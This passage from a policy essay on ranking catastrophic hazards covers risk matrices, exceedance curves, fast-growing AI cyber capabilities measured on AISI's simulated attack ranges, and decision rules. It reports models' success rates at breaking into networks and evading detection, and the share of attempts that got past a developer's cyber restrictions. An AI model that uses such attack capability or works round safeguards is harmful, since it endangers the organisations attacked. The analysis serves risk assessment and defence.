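| 10,000 | 0.32% | 0.20% |
| 100,000 | 0.010% | 0.040% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.008% |

On the UK grid, A ranks above B because both get the top grade for deaths and A is more likely. But B is far worse by expected deaths, with about 3,900 a year compared with 300 for A when the death toll is capped at 8 billion.

The simplest remedy is to extend the severity scale. Continuing the UK's fivefold steps up to 8 billion deaths would take nine more grades. In the earlier example, an epidemic that kills a million people and a grid attack that kills a thousand tied at 7 when their likelihood and severity grades were added. On the longer scale, the epidemic scores 11 and the attack still scores 7. Extending the scale would take almost no effort and would be worth doing even if planners changed nothing else, though they would still be grading only one scenario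 per hazard.

Another option is to publish the table itself. Insurers call this an exceedance curve, and Henderson and colleagues' return periods are one example. It doesn't require a mean, so disagreement about the far end of the tail doesn't change the other rows. B's expected deaths, by contrast, would halve if the ceiling were 800 million instead of 8 billion. The drawback is that curves can cross. A is more likely to kill 10,000 people but B is more likely to kill 100,000, so readers have to decide which size of disaster they care about. That seems better than ranking the risks by a single average, which hides that choice from readers.

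A regulator could instead limit the probability of catastrophe. If the limit were a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of more than a million deaths, A would pass, with a chance of about 1 in 316,000, and B would fail, with a chance of about 1 in 12,600. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban some dangers outright instead of weighing them against benefits. A limit avoids the need to estimate how far the tail extends, but it treats a million deaths and human extinction alike unless the regulator sets several limits. A very strict limit is also hard to enforce. With the allowance for error in the earlier example, no calculation could show that a hazard met a limit of 1 in 100 million.

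Risk-averse rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One such rule averages deaths over only the worst 1% of years, which gives about 13,900 for A and about 390,000 for B. By this measure B is 28 times as bad as A, compared with 13 times by expected deaths. Another rule squares each disaster's death toll, so one disaster that kills a million people counts as much as a million disasters that kill a thousand each. Without a ceiling on deaths, the average of the squared tolls is infinite for any Pareto exponent of 2 or below, including hazard A's. Risk-averse rules can therefore make the result depend almost entirely on the least certain part of the estimate.

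### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

One objection is that if rare extremes can dominate an estimate, anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can push it to the top of the list, however unlikely it is. Nordhaus's asteroid is one example. Chen and Wang discuss an older one, the St Petersburg paradox, in which a lottery pays $2 with probability ½, $4 with probability ¼, $8 with probability ⅛ and so on. The expected prize is infinite, but few people would pay more than $20 for a ticket.

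One reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but the result then depends on how finely someone divides the danger into scenarios. With a cut-off of 1 in a million, a disaster with a 1 in 100,000 chance would be counted. If the same disaster were described as 1,000 separate scenarios, each with a 1 in 100 million chance, all of them would be ignored.

A ceiling on harm works better, because it stops the imagined loss from growing faster than the probability shrinks. If the worst possible outcome is 8 billion deaths, a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of it is far less than one expected death. This doesn't help people who value all future generations at trillions of lives or more, who need some other reason not to let rare extremes dominate the estimate.

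The objection is weaker against the main estimates for AI than against the most speculative ones. A 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic is well within the range that people insure against. But many individual projects depend on tiny probabilities. The earlier example project, which might help or backfire, lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a million overall. A funder who ignored such small changes would reject it, and would also reject 1,000 similar projects that together lowered the chance by 0.1 percentage points. It makes more sense to judge the projects as a group, and to ask what evidence there is that each one would lower the risk at all.

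## When capabilities change faster than the scores

A ranking that handles rare extremes properly can still be out of date by the time anyone uses it. Most of the methods described so far assume that a hazard stays about as dangerous between rounds of scoring. That works for floods, but AI models can improve a great deal in that time.

### The time window can decide the order

Take two invented hazards. Hazard A causes 10 units of harm a year, every year. Hazard B starts at 2 units a year and doubles every six months, so its yearly rate after t years is 2 × 4ᵗ. B catches up with A when 4ᵗ = 5, which happens after about 14 months. B's total harm over T years is

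2 × (4ᵀ − 1) ÷ ln 4

| Window | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard B if growth stops after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 years | 20 | 21.6 | 12.3 |
| 5 years | 50 | about 1,480 | 36.3 |

Even when two planners agree about every input, the one looking one year ahead ranks A first by a wide margin, while the one looking five years ahead ranks B first by a factor of about 30.

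If the growth stops after a year, B levels off at 8 units a year and never overtakes A. If it stops six months later, B levels off at 16 units a year and causes 66 units over five years, more than A's 50. So the five-year ranking can depend on whether growth stops after 12 months or 18, which nobody can forecast with much confidence.

A short window limits the error from a bad extrapolation. But the UK register covers only two years for attacks, compared with five for accidents, and the shorter window leaves out the years when a growing threat would do most of its harm.

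### How fast one indicator moved

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, provides one of the best public records of a dangerous capability changing over time. A model has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
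| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Most of these figures come from Anterola and colleagues, and the first Mythos Preview result is from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, put Kimi K3, a Chinese model, through the test in July. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that by then the strongest American models were completing the attack six or seven times in ten and averaging 28.5 steps.

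The full-completion rate rose from zero to six in ten in two months, but the average number of steps completed rose more gradually. Full-completion rates tend to jump. If a model had the same chance of getting through each of the 32 steps, a 90% chance per step would give it a 3% chance of finishing (0.9³²), while 98.5% would give it 62%.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Anterola and colleagues note that 2 completions in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 again, it completed 3 in 10. In some of their failed attempts, the earlier models had a tenth of the usual budget of tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Still, if the true rate had been 20% all along, the three models from November to February would have had only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of failing all 35 of their combined attempts.

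Mythos Preview's score doubled without a new release, because AISI received a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack.

The Last Ones has weak defences, so AISI built harder networks. Two OpenAI models solved the hardest, Zero Energy, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, succeeded 12 times out of 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every attempt.

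Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company's network in some ways. Nobody was watching for intruders, one set of Windows protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Progress was less even in other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reports that the model scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evading detection, up from 51%. The model did not break into any fully hardened target. If attackers are held back by the difficulty of evading detection, completion rates on an unwatched network will overstate how fast the danger is growing.

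Tests can also stop being useful because models get too good at them. When SaferAI built its cyber risk models in December 2025, leading AI systems solved 55% of Cybench, one of the two benchmarks the risk models depend on. By July 2026 they solved about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench as saturated. An AI system that solves 93% of the tasks can gain only 7 more points, however much more dangerous it becomes. A risk estimate tied to a saturated benchmark therefore levels off, and the hazard can rank below others whose tests can still measure improvement.

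AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks has nearly reached this point. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

### Scores that came before the evidence

The experts in the Delphi study gave their scores between September and November 2025, before any model had completed The Last Ones. By the time their results appeared in June 2026, at least two had. The UK published its register in July. In November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

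Even the closest observers needed time to see this. On 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC described an increase that had begun in September. Both statements could be true, because criminals may have used AI for attacks they would have made anyway. In that case, AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks as a whole.

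The rankings may still be right. The Delphi scores covered five years and already put weapons and cyberattacks near the top. The register gives each of its new cyberattack scenarios a 5–25% chance over two years. Five months without such an attack would be 99% likely if the true chance were 5%, and 94% likely if it were 25%, so events since July don't yet show which figure is more accurate. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. More attacks of that sort don't necessarily make a disaster at a water company more likely.

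The scoring predates evidence that many of the scorers would now want to use. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and the two April models then beat both trends. Some of the Delphi experts may have expected this and scored accordingly, so the only way to find out whether the order would change is to ask them again.

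### Adaptation, shared causes and lead time

Unlike floods, attackers can change targets in response to defences. Suppose criminals attack banks 100 times a year and hospitals 20 times, 20% of attempts succeed, and each success does one unit of harm. Banks rank first, with 20 units of harm a year against 4 for hospitals. The government then pays for better bank defences, which cut the success rate at banks to 5%. If the criminals didn't change their behaviour, total harm would fall from 24 units to 9.

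Suppose the criminals respond by moving 60 of their attempts from banks to hospitals. Harm at banks falls to 2 units (40 × 0.05), but harm at hospitals rises to 16 (80 × 0.2). The total is 18, so the defences still helped, but they achieved only 40% of the expected benefit. Hospitals now rank first because the government acted on the old ranking.

Defenders adapt too. After the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June 2026 that AI could transform cyber operations within months, software makers issued patches at record rates. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. A warning that prompts this much work may look exaggerated afterwards, even if it was right at the time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon nevertheless expects AI-enabled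 attacks to grow, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

Developers' safeguards also change. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, which could offset a good part of the increase in capability. It would offset less against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, unless OpenAI blocked the account first.

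Another difficulty is that several hazards can grow for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High for both cyber offence and biological and chemical risk. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks is also close to the 4.2 months that METR's results imply for software tasks in general. This suggests that much of the progress comes from models getting better overall. But the hazards don't always grow together, since none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement.

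If every hazard triples, the total danger triples but the ranking stays the same, so a ranking should come with an estimate of the total. A shared cause also favours measures that reduce many hazards at once. If four hazards cause 100, 60, 40 and 20 units of harm, a programme that removes 10% of the largest averts 10 units, while one that removes 5% of all four averts 11. A planner who considers hazards one at a time might overlook the second programme.

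Safeguards also take time to build. If a defence against hazard B takes a year, work must start after two months for it to be ready when B overtakes A. At that point B is causing harm at only a quarter of A's rate. A government that waits until B ranks first by current harm will start a year later, so its defence will be ready a year late. During that year B causes about 22 units of harm, more than A causes in two years.

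For AI, the time defenders have to prepare depends partly on how soon open-weight models gain similar abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tests in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders have roughly that long before attackers can use the same abilities without a developer's safeguards. They may not have exclusive access for even that long, because competing closed models arrive sooner. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement.

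### Scoring more often

The obvious remedy is to update the scores more often. If a hazard doubles every six months, a score that was right at first is too low by a factor of four after a year, but by a factor of only 1.4 after three months. Publication delays also make scores outdated. The Delphi study was published about seven months after its last round, long enough for such a hazard to grow 2.2-fold.

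Asking hundreds of experts to complete three rounds of questions every quarter isn't realistic. Organisations could instead review the whole list once a year and rescore a single hazard whenever a key indicator moves by a set amount. This would save a lot of work, but reviewers would need to choose indicators that are far from saturated and replace them before they saturate. They would also miss changes that nobody had thought to measure.

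Frequent scoring can also make random variation look like a change in capability. A model with a true success rate of 20% has an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts at a simulated attack, and a 32% chance of succeeding at least three times. Officials who reordered their list after every test would sometimes be responding to chance.

Using an old method more often doesn't necessarily improve it. Jackson and colleagues point out that established frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable, and can't represent AI progress that makes existing flaws easier to exploit. They want institutions that maintain and update risk models. That seems right, since a published estimate will soon be largely out of date if nobody is responsible for revising it.

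### Triggers agreed in advance

A developer or regulator can also decide in advance which test results will require action. This avoids having to rescore every hazard when a result arrives, and makes it harder to change the threshold when a valuable product is waiting for release. OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 followed this kind of trigger.

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of triggers for cyber offence. The lowest applies when a model's rate of completing The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. Higher ones cover finding unknown flaws without help and breaking into well-defended networks. In July they thought AI could already find unknown flaws in open-source software, where one automated system had found 203, but could not yet break into well-defended networks. Zero Energy suggests that models were at least close to doing so by December.

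For the lowest trigger, Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts, the software around the model and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance, because a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one. They chose a cut-off of "above zero" because no model from before 2026 had completed the attack, and because any other cut-off, such as 5%, would need its own justification.

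To avoid relying on one lucky run, their rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they specify, a single success is always enough to meet that requirement. Kimi K3's one completion in ten gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so it would trigger the rule.

Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would fix this, but whether GPT-5.5 met the requirement would then depend on which result was used. A model would need three completions in ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 had two in the first published result and three in AISI's later one. Running more attempts would help more than refining the rule. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of completing the attack at least once in ten attempts, and a 79% chance in 30.

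A trigger also has to leave time to respond. Full completion comes late in a model's progress, and the first open-weight model to achieve it, Kimi K3, came only three months after Mythos Preview. A warning set at an average of 16 steps would have applied to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before the first completion. Earlier warnings bring more false alarms, so it would make sense to begin low-effort preparation at the early warning and impose burdensome restrictions at the later one.

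Triggers don't produce a ranking, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that no existing body could enforce theirs across companies.

### Putting growth and response time in the score

A ranking could take growth into account directly by estimating how harmful each hazard will be when a defence against it is ready:

projected rate = current rate × 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

With a lead time of 12 months, hazard B has a projected rate of 8 and stays behind hazard A's 10, but with a lead time of 18 months, B's projected rate rises to 16 and it moves ahead of A. A hazard therefore gets more weight if it is both growing quickly and slow to counter, which seems right for deciding where to start work.

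The weakness is that an error in the doubling time throws off the projection by an amount that grows exponentially with the lead time. Suppose harm from B grew at the speed AISI measured for cyber tasks, and the lead time was 18 months. AISI's November 2025 estimate of an eight-month doubling time gives a projected rate of 9.5, just below A's. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months gives 28.4, nearly three times A's. The April models then did better than either estimate predicted.

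Harm may not grow at the same rate as test scores. A model that can handle tasks twice as long won't necessarily double the number of victims, because criminals still have to find targets, avoid detection and collect the money. Reporting the current rate beside the projected rate for several doubling times would be safer than combining everything into one score. Multiplying a "speed" grade from 1 to 5 by the other grades would repeat the faulty arithmetic of the risk matrix.

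### A break in the trend

For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm, because there is no single route to harm for a risk model to describe. Their procedure is to measure AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. A substantial speed-up would trigger stronger measures, whichever hazard it later affected.

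It can be hard to tell a real break in the trend from measurement error. If the trend is AISI's 4.7-month doubling time and the threshold is progress at twice that speed, the length of task a model can complete would grow 1.6-fold in three months on the trend and 2.4-fold at the threshold. A measurement error of about 55% could make one look like the other. Over a year, the growth would be 5.9-fold on the trend and 34-fold at the threshold, a gap too large to confuse, but by then AI might have been speeding up its own development for a year.

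The result also depends on how often analysts redraw the trend. Progress with a doubling time of 4.7 months was a clear acceleration compared with AISI's November estimate but normal compared with its February one. If analysts keep updating the baseline, progress can speed up gradually without ever departing from the trend. A baseline fixed at a stated date would expose this gradual acceleration, just as OpenAI's 2021 baseline catches small increases from one model to the next.

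Even a clear break doesn't show why progress sped up. Developers might have bought more chips or found a better training method, with little help from AI. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Crossing the threshold is still a good reason to investigate, and a regulator could reasonably ask for extra safeguards in the meantime, since a jump in capability needs attention whatever caused it.

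### Choices that work in many futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for long-range problems, such as water supply, where nobody can forecast well enough to find the best choice. Analysts work out how each plan would do in many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and try to improve it. They want a plan that does acceptably in most of those futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

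Hazards A and B can illustrate this over five years. Suppose a budget can remove half of either hazard. Split between them, it removes 30% of each, because the first money spent on a hazard does the most good. The table gives the harm averted, with the share of the best available result in brackets:

| What happens to B | Everything on A | Everything on B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 25 (100%) | 5 (20%) | 18 (72%) |
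| Growth stops after 12 months | 25 (97%) | 18 (70%) | 26 (100%) |
| Growth stops after 18 months | 25 (72%) | 33 (95%) | 35 (100%) |
| Growth continues | 25 (3%) | 738 (100%) | 458 (62%) |

The split never achieves less than 62% of the best result. Spending everything on A can achieve as little as 3%, and spending everything on B as little as 20%. A government that wanted at least 60% in every future would choose the split without estimating how likely each future is.

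A different definition of "acceptable" gives a different answer. If the government wanted to minimise the largest number of units it could lose by choosing wrongly, it would spend everything on B. The most it could then lose is 20 units, when B doesn't grow, whereas with the split it could lose 280. The answer also depends on which futures are included, and adding enough alarming ones could make almost any precaution look necessary. Robust decision making avoids probabilities at the start, but a government still has to judge how plausible the worst futures are before it spends a lot of money on them.

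The method works best for measures that are useful at any speed of AI progress, such as installing security updates promptly. Better basic security would have helped against the recent AI-assisted attacks, and it would help against ordinary criminals even if AI stopped improving.

The protections that security agencies recommend may not be enough against the strongest models. Zero Energy already had many of them, although its software updates dated from before September 2026. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in the same week as those results, urged organisations to reassess their risks. A hospital that follows this advice could prepare for an attack that gets past its defences by keeping backups that intruders can't reach and planning how to treat patients while its computers are down. These preparations would also help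 after a faulty software update or a power cut.
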